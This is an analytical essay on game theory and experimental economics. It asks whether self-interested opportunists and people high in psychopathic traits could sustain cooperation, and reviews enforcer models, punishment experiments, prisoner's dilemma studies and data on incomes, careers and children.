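Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, asked what would make self-interested enforcers do their job. In their model, enforcers lose something when they punish, but they benefit from everyone else's cooperation, for instance because it generates the revenue for their salaries. They punish cheats because, if they didn't, all the producers would stop cooperating and the enforcers would lose that benefit.

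When enforcers can punish effectively, it works best if they punish a cheat once, as harshly as they are willing to, and everybody then returns to cooperation immediately. If the cheat's neighbours also shun him, this can make the enforcers less willing to punish. Suppose an enforcer gains 1 point from each round of cooperation and w is 0.9. All later rounds are then worth 9 points to him, so he will bear a cost of up to 9 to protect them. If every offence also led the community to suspend cooperation for five rounds, the later rounds would be worth only about 5.3 points to him, and he would bear a cost of no more than that. Where enforcers are less effective, the community does better to combine their punishments with ostracism or amends by the offender.

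This model offers a way out of Kant's regress. Higher officials can discipline lower ones, and ordinary people discipline those at the top by withdrawing their cooperation. Watching a few officials is also easier than watching everyone. But people must still notice that an official has taken a bribe and expect each other to react. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that, in practice, enforcers may also use their power to rob the people they are supposed to protect.

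The economic historian Avner Greif compared two groups of medieval merchants. The Maghribi traders relied on enforcement within their own community, while their Genoese rivals relied more on public institutions. Greif argued that the Genoese system proved more efficient as trade expanded.

### Binmore against Gintis and Bowles

Economists disagree about whether self-interest can sustain a large society's norms without help from conscience or anger. Binmore thinks it largely does. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, retells his example of a shopkeeper who takes a little boy's money and then hands over the sweets. A shopkeeper who kept both would lose far more than the price of the sweets, because the boy would tell everyone. The shopkeeper would say he is only doing what is right, and Binmore can accept that he means it. But he claims that such scruples last only where people give up little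 by following them, because people eventually learn to ignore a norm that keeps them poor.

Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles think this leaves out strong reciprocity, a disposition to cooperate and to punish cheats at one's own cost even without any prospect of repayment. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects that the equilibria of the folk theorem are not dynamically stable when there are several players. A population that strayed from one might not return to it, even if nobody could gain by being the only one to deviate. Critics on this side add that people discount the future, often deal with strangers only once, and rarely know how others have behaved. They conclude that cooperation in large groups needs strong reciprocity.

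Binmore's *Why do people cooperate?* answers both points. He replied that Gintis's standard of stability would rule out every strategy without random choices in an indefinitely repeated game, for the same reason that none of them is evolutionarily stable. Evolution does not stop in such games, and he expects populations to drift for long periods among equilibria with the same payoffs. He also argued that enforcement takes little extra effort in a small community because people watch each other anyway. His neighbours in a village, for example, enjoyed keeping track of his eccentric visitors. Gradually increasing sanctions keep most potential offenders in line with little effort, and an insider who treats an outsider as one of the group risks losing his place in it.

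Andreozzi, describing Binmore's earlier work, explains how a costly habit of punishing might persist among people who learn from experience. One person proposes how to divide 4 euros, either equally or with 3 for himself. The other can reject an unequal offer, in which case both get nothing. Suppose 90% of people make equal offers and 90% reject unequal ones. A proposer who switches to unequal offers reduces his average payoff from 2 euros to 30 cents. Someone who stops rejecting unequal offers gains only about 10 cents on average, because he rarely receives one. People therefore give up making unequal offers much faster than they give up rejecting them. Once nobody makes unequal offers, being willing to reject them costs nothing, and the norm can last as long as at least a third of people would still do so.

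These replies are persuasive about villages and about norms that people seldom test, but they do not show that self-interest is enough among strangers. In Binmore's own example, the Orma, an East African people, contribute to village projects such as schools because their neighbours enforce the custom. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger reported that similar appeals at regional or national level are corrupt, as Binmore would predict. He too expects people to need central policing outside families, local communities and long business relationships.

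Models of large populations partly support both sides. They support Gintis's suspicion that cooperation among anonymous strangers is fragile, since a few constant defectors can destroy it. But in those models gossip and public records restore cooperation without changing people's motives. A few reciprocators may also do much to sustain it. Binmore describes a labour market of eight employers and nine workers who never know whom they are dealing with. If each person has a one-in-eight chance of being a committed reciprocator, there is an equilibrium in which employers pay well throughout and nobody shirks until the last round. However, wages in this example are public and the market has only seventeen people, so the result may not hold in a large society.

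### How costly is punishment outside the laboratory?

Strong reciprocity theorists rely heavily on experiments in which people pay to punish cheats. Guala accepts these experiments as evidence about people's motives but objects to the claim that the same kind of punishment sustains cooperation in everyday life. He points out that the field studies cited in defense of this claim often describe punishment without showing that the punishers lost anything by it.

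The most systematic evidence Guala discusses comes from Polly Wiessner's work with the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. She estimated that 8% of punishment episodes had bad consequences for the punishers, but she included broken friendships and the loss of a group member. None of the bad consequences came from cases about sharing food or shirking. Physical confrontations occurred in 2% of episodes and never led to serious injury. He concludes that punishers in her 171 cases lost almost nothing material.

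People can keep the burden of punishment small by sharing it, as in an incident that the anthropologist Colin Turnbull recorded among the Mbuti of central Congo. The Mbuti hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. One man, Cephu, secretly set up his net in front of everyone else's and made the first catch. The others criticised and ridiculed him, so nobody had to confront him alone, and one of the leading men told him that he could leave if he thought himself too important for them. Cephu's few families could not hunt on their own, so he gave in. The group took all his meat and ate it, so none was wasted, and later somebody brought him some food.

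Costly revenge is common in small societies, but mostly over sexual rivalry, and Guala argues that it tends to break groups apart. The Hadza of East Africa say they usually deal with a lazy or stingy person by moving camp.

Gintis and Fehr argue instead that strong reciprocity is everywhere, which makes punishment that burdens the punisher rare. In the numerical illustration above, a town where 99% of people would punish has no offences and so no punishments to observe. The number of punishments alone therefore doesn't show how many people are willing to punish. But Cephu and the people in Wiessner's cases had already offended, and responding to them still put little burden on the punishers. Gintis and Fehr's stronger point is that coordinated punishment works only if individuals are willing to take part. For example, someone had to speak first against Cephu.

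Guala himself says that small societies are a poor test of strong reciprocity, because their members know each other and expect to go on living together, so weaker motives could produce the same behaviour. His criticism removes much of the field evidence for costly punishment, but it doesn't show that opportunists would manage equally well, since the Ju/'hoansi and the Mbuti presumably had consciences and tempers like other people.

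### What a society of opportunists would need

Kant's devils could not rely on anyone to punish out of indignation, so they would need public records that linked each offence to the offender even if he changed his name or moved away. They would also have to check the records, since clerks would take bribes to falsify them.

Their enforcers would have to earn more by enforcing the rules than by taking bribes or plundering the public. A share of the fines is not enough, as the guard's case shows. Enforcers need something larger to lose, such as a well-paid post that they keep only while they cooperate, and somebody able to take it away.

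The devils would also need to prevent any group from becoming strong enough to rewrite the rules for its own benefit. Folk theorem equilibria protect a society against a person who breaks the rules alone, but not necessarily against people who act together. Suppose that 100 painters earn 3 points each, and that 60 of them agree with the guards to take 1 point from each of the other 40. If the guards take no share, the 60 now earn about 3.7 each. The victims keep working for the 2 points they have left because they would get only 1 if cooperation collapsed, and nobody in the majority gains by objecting.

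A constitution can make such a plan harder by dividing power among groups with conflicting interests, as Kant intended, but it fails once enough of those groups find a common interest. Honest people might be tempted by the same plan, but those who had promised to respect the old rules would at least have a reason to refuse their share that an opportunist would lack.

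## Experiments with people, including those high in psychopathic traits

Theorists choose how many honest people and opportunists to put in their models, so it takes experiments to establish how many real people behave in each way and what changes their behaviour. In a typical experiment, volunteers use a computer to play a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game with anonymous partners for small sums of money.

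### What moves ordinary players

People respond to the chance of meeting again much as theory predicts. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had students play a long series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and a fixed chance of another round. When another round was too unlikely for selfish players to sustain cooperation, students cooperated less as they gained experience. Some groups learned to cooperate when another round was likely enough, but others did not, as the folk theorem would suggest.

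Punishment also changes what people do, even when the punisher has nothing to gain. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), asked students in small groups how much money they would put into a common project, then let them pay to reduce each other's earnings. The researchers reshuffled the groups every round, so nobody could benefit later from reforming a free-rider. Many students punished free-riders anyway. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell otherwise.

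Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter later ran a similar experiment in cities around the world. In some cities, people also punished generous contributors, and the opportunity to punish was much less effective at increasing cooperation there. Punishment therefore helps honest people only if it is directed at cheats.

### A minority that would not cheat first

Most laboratory sessions are too short to show whether cooperation lasts, so Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had the same people play online on twenty consecutive weekdays. Each day they played twenty ten-round games, each with a new, anonymous partner. The payoffs were 7 for cheating a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 1 for being cheated. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, and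 they earned $107 each on average.

Players cooperated in over 80% of first rounds, even though everyone knew when a game would end and, by backward induction, two opportunists would defect from the first round. The first defection in a game came earlier and earlier during the first week, then its timing stabilized. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout.

Two kinds of player produced this pattern. Fifty-eight learned to defect in the tenth round, and many later began defecting in the ninth or eighth. The other 36, or 38%, kept cooperating until their partner defected, and did so in at least 80% of their games after the first week. In a final survey, some of these steady cooperators said they wanted a good result for both players or felt guilty about defecting first. Others thought cooperation would pay in the long run, so not all of them were strictly honest.

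From the second day onwards, steady cooperators earned less than the other players every day. Two steady cooperators earned 50 points each in a game, but if one of them met a player who cheated in the ninth round, the cooperator earned only 44 while the cheater still earned 50.

But the cheats also depended on the steady cooperators. Mao and colleagues simulated a population of players who learned from experience and chose whatever seemed most profitable. Without steady cooperators, defection spread back to the first round. When steady cooperators made up 40% of the population, defection spread back only to about the eighth round, as it had among the human players, and cooperation then remained stable for at least 4,000 games. The outcome changed when steady cooperators made up about 10% of the population.

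That figure follows from the payoffs. Suppose all the other opportunists defect from the first round. Against a steady cooperator, a player who waits until the last round to cheat earns 52 points, 18 more than the 34 he would earn by defecting from the start. Against an early defector, he earns 28 instead of 30, a loss of 2. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when more than 1 partner in 10 is a steady cooperator.

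The experiment may overstate how well cooperation lasts among strangers. Players could work out that they were meeting the same few dozen people repeatedly, though they could not recognise them, and cooperation was unusually high from the first day.

### Forty rounds between high and low scorers

Mao and colleagues inferred people's character from the way they played. To find out whether psychopathic traits make a difference, researchers have to measure them separately, as Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) did with 448 male psychology students at a Canadian university in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*. The students rated 26 statements, such as "I often admire a really clever scam", on the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, which gives totals from 26 to 104. One part of the scale measures *primary* psychopathy, meaning selfishness and manipulation, and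 the other measures *secondary* psychopathy, meaning impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour.

The researchers recruited 31 students from the highest-scoring quarter and 29 from the lowest. The high scorers averaged 65.7 on the scale and the low scorers 45.0. Each student played 40 rounds with one partner, sitting back to back in silence. Eight pairs had two low scorers, nine had two high scorers, and thirteen had one of each.

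A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 points and the cooperator got 0. Each player earned 2.5 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. Partners who took turns defecting could therefore earn as much as partners who always cooperated, so some defections may have been part of a fair exchange. The stakes were also tiny. At 1 cent a point, two students who always cooperated would have earned a dollar each, and two who always defected would have earned 40 cents each, on top of $5 for taking part.

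Balbuena and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people who scored high and low in psychopathic traits defected, though they had expected high scorers to defect more. Pairs of low scorers defected about as much as pairs of high scorers, and the odds of defection were about half as high in mixed pairs.

The differences in earnings come from a regression that adjusts for the players' moves and the round number. Taking a low scorer who plays another low scorer as the baseline, the estimates imply these differences in points per round:

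| | Partner is a low scorer | Partner is a high scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorer | 0 | +0.33 |
| High scorer | +0.54 | −0.17 |

High scorers therefore earned more with low scorers than with each other. Balbuena and colleagues report a loss of 1.04 points a round in pairs of high scorers, but that number is an interaction term, which has to be added to the separate effects of being a high scorer and of having one as a partner (0.54 + 0.33 − 1.04 = −0.17). A high scorer who switched from a low-scoring partner to a high-scoring one would lose about 0.71 points a round.

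The table gives little evidence that high scorers exploited low scorers. Low scorers also earned slightly more in mixed pairs than with each other, though the difference of 0.33 may be due to chance. Within mixed pairs, high scorers earned only about 0.2 points a round more than their partners. Both may have earned more in mixed pairs simply because those pairs defected less.

The students' actual totals were almost identical, with high scorers averaging 73.5 points over the 40 rounds and low scorers 74.0. High scorers lost in pairs with each other what they gained in mixed pairs, and 18 of the 31 had been placed with another high scorer. If high scorers were rare, nearly all of them would have low-scoring partners, and by the same estimates they would earn more than low scorers. Mealey's theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it here comes from thirty pairs of students.

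### Does harsh retaliation promote cooperation?

After a partner defected, high scorers defected 78% of the time and low scorers 68%. The two groups had similar rates of unprovoked defection, in the first round or after a partner had cooperated, at 42% and 45%. Balbuena and colleagues suggest that people high in psychopathy punish harshly, that the prospect of this punishment deters others from cheating, and that psychopathy may therefore promote cooperation.

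Whether retaliation deters a partner can be checked from these percentages. Suppose that he plays for a long time with someone who follows a group's average rates. The table gives his earnings per round, with tit-for-tat added for comparison:

| His partner | If he always cooperates | If he always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Average high scorer | 1.45 | 1.88 |
| Average low scorer | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| Tit-for-tat player | 2.5 | 1 |

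Constant defection brings 0.90 points more than constant cooperation against the low scorer, but only 0.43 more against the high scorer. The high scorer's harsher retaliation removes about half of the gain from defecting, but a selfish partner would still do better to defect, because the high scorer also defects so often on people who cooperate. Tit-for-tat deters cheating because it rewards cooperation as reliably as it punishes defection. If the high scorer cut his unprovoked defections from 42% to below 25%, cooperation would become the better of the two policies without any harsher retaliation.

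The students' behaviour gives the claim mixed support. The low rate of defection in mixed pairs is consistent with it. But if harsh retaliation promoted cooperation, pairs of high scorers should have cooperated especially well, and they did not. Students in general were also not significantly less likely to defect when their partner was a high scorer. The difference in retaliation is less certain than it looks, because the chi-squared test assumes that choices are independent, and each student made 40.

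"Punishment" is also a loose term for this retaliation. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment gave up money to punish free-riders. But in a prisoner's dilemma, someone who expects to be cheated again earns 1 point by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so he may retaliate just to protect himself. Balbuena and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask their student participants whether they wanted to punish their partners or avoid further losses.

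The evidence conflicts on how people high in psychopathic traits respond to the threat of punishment. *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* reports that people higher in primary psychopathy broke fairness norms more often whether or not their partner could take revenge. *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits* found that they offered strangers less money even when the stranger could punish them, though the money was imaginary. But Balbuena and colleagues cite an experiment in which socially fearless players did well against forgiving opponents and badly against harsh ones, and they suggest that such people adjust to the punishment they expect. The opportunist described in theory would adjust in this way. If many people high in psychopathic traits do not, a society's penalties will restrain them less than they would restrain that opportunist.

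### Simulated descendants of the students

Balbuena and colleagues then turned each group's average rates of defection into a strategy and let these strategies compete in a computer. The population began with 90% low scorers, 5% high scorers and 5% tit-for-tat players. In all 50 runs, tit-for-tat drove out both of the others. The reason is visible in what each strategy earned over 40 rounds:

| | Against low scorers | Against high scorers | Against tit-for-tat |
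|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| High scorers | 81 | 75 | 78 |
| Tit-for-tat | 78 | 74 | 100 |

Tit-for-tat earned less than its partner in matches with either group of students, but did extremely well with its own kind.

The researchers next replaced strict tit-for-tat with "Prodigal" tit-for-tat, which defects without provocation 15% of the time and ignores 15% of its partner's defections. High scorers now drove out both rivals in all 50 runs, although this took about 57,000 generations, compared with 11,000 for strict tit-for-tat's victory. Two prodigal players earned only 86 points each when they met, compared with 100 each for two strict players. A modest amount of cheating and leniency among the cooperators was enough to eliminate their advantage.

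These one-sided results may depend on how the simulation paired its players. Balbuena and colleagues explain them by adding up each strategy's scores in the three matchups with equal weight, which puts tit-for-tat far ahead. But if people met at random in a town that was 90% low scorers, 90% of everyone's matches would be with low scorers. High scorers would then average 80.6 points, low scorers 79.8 and tit-for-tat players 78.9, so tit-for-tat's share of the town would shrink at first. If the only other players were low scorers, tit-for-tat players would need to make up more than 10% of the town to get ahead, unless they clustered together.

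The high scorers' win over low scorers is also fragile. Against one kind of student they earned 81 points to the low scorers' 80, and against the other kind, 75 to 74. A one-point advantage is decisive over thousands of generations, but this one comes from the average behaviour of two groups of about thirty students, and another sample might easily reverse it.

### Cheating the people who matter least

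A patient opportunist should cheat people from whom he has little to gain later. In *The strategy of psychopathy* (2013), Matthew Gervais and colleagues looked for this pattern in students who talked with strangers and then played a single prisoner's dilemma with them, which they had not been told to expect. According to a related article on the same conversations, *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, students higher in primary psychopathy were less likely to cooperate with people who had interrupted them often. They were also less likely to cooperate if the conversation had revealed no common ground, such as a shared acquaintance or field of study.

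Gervais and colleagues took both results to mean that people with moderate psychopathic traits defect selectively, against partners whose future value seems low. In a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021), they say they think clinical psychopathy may be advantageous only where people can exploit others unconditionally, while a milder form could help in more settings, wherever people occasionally have a chance to cheat someone unimportant to them.

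The result about common ground fits this account well, since people with mutual friends are more likely to meet again and to hear about each other. The result about interruptions is more ambiguous, because a student annoyed at being interrupted may defect out of spite. The researchers observed the interruptions rather than assigning them at random, so something else about those conversations could explain the difference. In *Why It Pays to Be a Bit of a Psychopath*, Gervais told Lewis only that such flexibility could be one reason psychopathic traits persist.

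### Why a forgiving opponent flatters a cheat

In *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (2008), Andreas Mokros and colleagues compared 24 male psychopathic inpatients with 24 men from the general population. The patients, some of them criminals, defected more often and earned more. These clinical cases are much closer to what most people mean by psychopaths than students with high questionnaire scores are.

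Their opponent, however, was a computer playing tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. A player who defects every other round never triggers retaliation and, with the painters' payoffs, would average 4 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, the same behaviour would average only 2.5. The higher rewards are therefore evidence of how well cheating works against an opponent that does not punish single defections and cannot learn from them.

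Cheating more than that can reduce a player's payoff even against such an opponent. In *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Testori, Harris and colleagues, 2019), 192 people played 30 rounds online against a computer that also played tit-for-two-tats, except that it always defected in the last two rounds. Half of the players believed that their opponent was human. Each player ran an imaginary electronics shop and chose between the standard price, which counted as cooperation, and a sale price. The possible profits were 40, 30, 20 and 10%.

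More than half of the players behaved roughly as if they had decided to defect in every round. Over the whole game, constant defection scores 640 points, constant cooperation 860, and alternating between the two 1,010. The most common strategy therefore did much worse than simple honesty. But the players received £2 regardless of their score, and the instructions encouraged them to get the highest score, so they may have tried to beat the other shop instead of getting as many points as possible.

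Psychopathic traits had only a small influence on how people played. Players with more *fearless dominance*, a mixture of social boldness and immunity to stress, cooperated slightly less, but the trait accounted for only about 3% of the variation between players and was not clearly linked to any particular strategy. Colder players were more likely to follow one forgiving strategy and less likely to follow another, a result with no obvious explanation. Smiles and frowns from the supposed opponent made no difference, whether players scored high or low on psychopathic traits.

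Earlier experiments also had conflicting results. Testori and colleagues mention one from 1976 in which men high in psychopathic traits defected no more than others, and a later one in which such traits were associated with less cooperation, but only among men. The result may depend on the questionnaire used to measure the traits, since in the later experiment the association appeared with the Levenson scale but not with another common measure.

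### Trust among prisoners

Prisons contain many more people with psychopathic traits than universities do. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021) recruited 176 men in two Greek prisons, 105 of whom played a single prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous fellow inmate. The payoffs were 9, 7, 3 and 1 points, and 55% of the men cooperated. At that rate, defecting would earn 6.3 points on average and cooperating 4.3, so the men who cooperated gave up money to do so.

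The defectors averaged 62.4 on the Levenson scale and the cooperators 54.7. The defectors scored higher on both parts of the scale, so impulsiveness alone does not explain the difference. The opportunist theory would predict this result in a single game, because a callous person has no reason to hold back when there are no later rounds.

Some of the same men played a trust game in which the first player could choose a guaranteed €10 for each player or let the second player decide. The second player could divide €40 equally or take €35 and leave the first with €5. About 65% of second players divided the money equally. Those who took the €35 had an average psychopathy score of 64.8, compared with 54.6 for those who divided equally. Their scores were higher only on the primary part of the scale, so refusing to repay trust was associated more with callousness than with impulsiveness.

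Trusting another prisoner earned nearly €15 on average, compared with €10 for the safe option, and would have earned more than the safe option as long as over a third of second players shared equally. Yet only 45% of first players trusted. Most of the rest would have earned more if they had expected more of their fellow inmates to share.

The scores need some caution. Balafoutas and colleagues had complete questionnaires from only 77 of the 105 men who played the prisoner's dilemma, and suspected that some had answered so as to make a good impression on the prison authorities. The high scorers in the Canadian experiment were male psychology students in the top quarter of their class, which is not a diagnosis of psychopathy. They averaged 65.7 on the same scale, more than the prisoners who defected. A self-report questionnaire can rank people who answer it in similar circumstances, but the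 students and prisoners did not, so the higher average doesn't show that the students were more psychopathic.

### When high scorers join a group

A few people who cheat may affect more than their own partners. Testori, Eisenbarth and Hoyle tested this with 190 students in Southampton in *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*. They arranged groups of five to eleven in a ring, so that each student had the same two neighbours for all 50 rounds. Cooperating meant giving up 20 points so that each neighbour gained 60, and students could not help one neighbour and refuse the other. Each student gained 100 points a round if everyone cooperated and nothing if nobody did.

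The researchers filled some groups only with students who scored low on a psychopathy questionnaire. In other groups, about 20% or 50% of members had scored in the top quarter of the sample. The odds that a student cooperated were about 60% lower in the 50% groups than in the low-scoring groups. The 20% groups cooperated a little less than the low-scoring groups, but the difference over the whole game was not statistically significant.

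Being in a half-and-half group reduced cooperation even after the researchers controlled for each student's own score, which then had no significant effect. Low scorers in these groups apparently cooperated less too. The rules of the game help explain this, because a student who stopped helping a defecting neighbour also had to stop helping the neighbour on the other side. That neighbour might then do the same, so defection could spread around the ring much as it does in Kandori's model.

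The size of this effect is hard to trust for two reasons. First, the students' scores were so close together that "high" meant little more than 3 points above the average, in a sample that already scored well below the general population. Second, the main comparison is between only nine groups and eight, and students in a group influence each other, so a group that starts badly may stay bad for reasons unrelated to personality. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between individuals but not for these differences between groups, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

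The effect, if it is real, applies to groups with far more high scorers than most people meet. If 1% of people are psychopaths, more than nine in ten randomly assembled groups of nine contain none. The effect may still apply to groups that attract or select such people.

### Being ahead of one's partner

Most of these experiments compare cheats with honest people in general, but a person may notice only whether the individual he deals with is ahead of him. In *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, Pulcu (2024) argues that selfish opponents endanger cooperative people. He reanalysed an experiment in which 50 volunteers made 120 offers to each of two computer opponents. The "prosocial" opponent was programmed to favour equal divisions, and the "individualistic" one to favour mainly a larger share for itself. If an opponent rejected an offer,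 neither side received anything.

Pulcu translated these offers into a prisoner's dilemma. He counted volunteers as cooperating when they chose whichever of two offers the opponent seemed more likely to accept, and opponents as cooperating when they accepted. The volunteers cooperated more than either opponent, and the individualistic opponent took more of the money than they did.

He then calculated what would happen if each pair continued indefinitely. The individualistic opponent came out ahead of the volunteer in 70% of pairs, while the prosocial opponent did so in only 14%. Pulcu describes the 70% as a risk of "extinction" for human players. But the experiment did not eliminate or replace any players, and average projected earnings did not differ statistically significantly between volunteers and their opponents.

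The word is also misleading because a strategy can succeed without outscoring any partner, as tit-for-tat did in Axelrod's tournaments. In Pulcu's own projections, both sides earned more in pairs with a prosocial opponent. The individualistic computer often earned more than the person it dealt with, but less than the prosocial computer earned with the same people.

People may also resist unfair partners. In another experiment, volunteers unknowingly played against computer programs that used either Press and Dyson's extortion or a generous strategy. As *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* points out, the volunteers would have earned most by cooperating in every round with either program, but with the extortionate one this would also have made the outcome as unequal as possible. Pulcu cites an earlier study in which extortionate programs beat people but lowered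 their own earnings by doing so, and another in which extortion earned more than generosity when the game lasted 500 rounds. An extortioner may therefore need both a victim who has no one else to play with and a long time to wear down that victim's resistance.

### Partners who cannot leave

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the players' partners, and the players could not leave them. A student in Balbuena and colleagues' experiment who disliked his partner's conduct could respond only by defecting. If he always cooperated with an average high scorer, he would earn 1.45 points a round. If he could leave and find someone who always cooperated, he would earn 2.5 and have no need to retaliate.

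The players could not warn anyone about a cheater either. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* discusses Mealey's point that a fixed habit of cheating may lead to losses in the long run, because people who know a player's reputation deal with him less. The experiments leave out this loss almost entirely, and to that extent they understate how much cheaters lose.

Experiments with fixed pairs also leave out the cheat's freedom to move on to people who have not heard of him. A high scorer who had to spend 40 rounds with a retaliating partner might have done much better with 40 new partners. How these two freedoms balance out depends on how fast a reputation spreads, which these experiments cannot measure.

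## Incomes, careers and children of honest and exploitative people

Data on incomes, promotions and families reflect real life, where people can stop dealing with a cheat and the cheat can find others to exploit. Some of these data also cover many years, so they can include losses that come long after a cheat's gains.

Researchers measure selfishness, disagreeableness, psychopathy or tolerance of lying, usually with questionnaires, because no survey can identify opportunists in the theorist's sense. A patient opportunist may look unselfish on any of these measures, so the results better describe people who are openly selfish or callous.

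### Selfishness and income

*Generosity Pays* (Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies comparing the incomes and numbers of children of selfish and unselfish people. Two used surveys from a single point in time, and two followed the same people over several years. Unselfish people tended to earn more and have more children than selfish people. The most unselfish people had the most children, but moderately unselfish people earned the most.

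A single survey cannot show whether generosity raises incomes or whether people with high incomes can afford to be generous, but the studies that followed people over time help. In PsyPost's *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money*, Kimmo Eriksson, one of the researchers, says that people who were more generous at one time tended to have larger increases in income and number of children in the following years. Money they already had can hardly explain those later increases, though a secure upbringing might make people both more generous and more successful. Eriksson thinks unselfish people may do better because they build stronger social relations, but says this cannot be tested with the data.

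Contrary to this result, respondents in a further survey by the same team generally thought that selfish people would have higher incomes. This may be because people can see when a selfish man takes the larger share of a deal, but not the deals that others decided not to offer him.

### Power at work

A selfish person might still rise higher in an organisation than his pay suggests. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, tested this with former students of American universities who had filled in personality questionnaires before starting their careers. One trait measured was disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. About 14 years later, the researchers asked 457 of the former students how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked. They repeated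 the study with 214 other former students and also asked their coworkers.

Disagreeable people had gained no detectable advantage. Someone one standard deviation more disagreeable than average had 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first group (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14) and 0.02 more in the second (−0.12 to 0.15). Someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average had about 0.25 more in both. The results are consistent with a small benefit or a small loss from disagreeableness, but not with a benefit as large as that from extraversion.

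The coworkers' ratings suggest why. The table gives correlations from the second group:

| Behaviour at work | With disagreeableness 14 years earlier | With power now |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Helping and caring about others | −0.23 | 0.36 |
| Doing the job well | −0.11 | 0.45 |
| Building useful alliances | −0.09 | 0.49 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less helpful, which was associated with having less power. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Competence and alliances had the strongest links with power, and disagreeable people had no advantage in either. (The last two figures in the middle column may be due to chance.) This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, so some people may have started to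 intimidate their colleagues only after being promoted.

Anderson and colleagues also asked how harsh, suspicious and selfish each person's workplace was, and checked whether disagreeable people did better in the nastier ones. In the first group they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant in either group.

People whose careers had gone badly may be missing from these results. The first study left out anyone in an organisation with fewer than five employees and anyone who worked alone, including those who did so after quarrelling with every employer. Only about a third of the people invited took part.

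### Psychopathic traits among leaders

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé looked at psychopathic traits more directly in *Shall we serve the dark lords?*, a meta-analysis of 92 studies. Credé's university, Iowa State (2018), reported that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but the relationship was weak. Medical News Today reports that they were also slightly less likely to be effective as leaders. Harms said that such leaders neither helped nor harmed their companies' profits, but that their subordinates would still hate them.

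The results differed between men and women. Landay and Harms write that organisations fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies when they choose leaders, whereas women who behave in stereotypically male ways are penalised for it. A callous person's gains may therefore depend on what others will tolerate from him or her.

In a study of 203 corporate professionals, 3.9% reached the clinical threshold for psychopathy. *Is it good to be bad?*, a review of the evolutionary evidence (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022), compares this with about 1% of the general population. But 3.9% of 203 is only eight people, compared with an expected two, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The study also included only people who already had good jobs.

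Samples like this can mislead in either direction. Suppose cheats in some trade earn 3 points on average, the same as honest people, but half of them earn 5 and the other half 1. A researcher who studies executives will mostly meet the successful half and may conclude that cheating pays, while one who studies prisoners will meet the other half and may conclude that it ruins people. Hume's careful knave, who never gets caught and lies on questionnaires, would pass for honest in both studies, and his earnings would raise the average recorded for honest people.

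### Is callousness or impulsiveness the handicap?

A single psychopathy score combines callousness with impulsiveness, and the two may have opposite effects on a career. According to *On the (number of) aversive traits*, only callousness in itself involves ill will towards others. It is also the only one of the two traits that the opportunist described by theorists has.

The evidence that Ene and colleagues review suggests that impulsiveness is more harmful to the person who has it than callousness or manipulation. People who scored high for impulsive and antisocial behaviour had worse health and died earlier, probably because they were reckless. Callous and manipulative traits were associated with higher intelligence and better planning than impulsive traits were, and in some samples with less anxiety. Ene and colleagues conclude that callousness and manipulation may be more useful to the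 person who has them.

However, workplace results make it doubtful that callousness is harmless. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people. People high in psychopathy performed worse at their jobs, but so did people high in *Machiavellianism*, a ruthless readiness to manipulate others for personal goals. Since this trait is mainly about manipulation, impulsiveness probably does not explain all of the poorer performance.

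Both effects may matter little in practice. A review described in a British Psychological Society article found that psychopathy had a very weak effect on work outcomes, and an even weaker one among people in authority. Performance is also an imperfect measure of pay, since a manipulative employee might do worse work but take credit for someone else's.

### Children and the spread of psychopathic traits

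If psychopathic traits are partly inherited, they will become more common when people who have them leave more surviving descendants than others do, whether or not those people are rich or happy. Ene and colleagues cite estimates that genes account for 40 to 60% of the variation in psychopathy, but they found inconsistent results on the number of children. Some studies reported that people high in psychopathic traits had more children, some reported that they had fewer, and some linked only the manipulative traits to larger families. Some studies included young adults, who may have children later, and the samples ranged from the general public to convicts.

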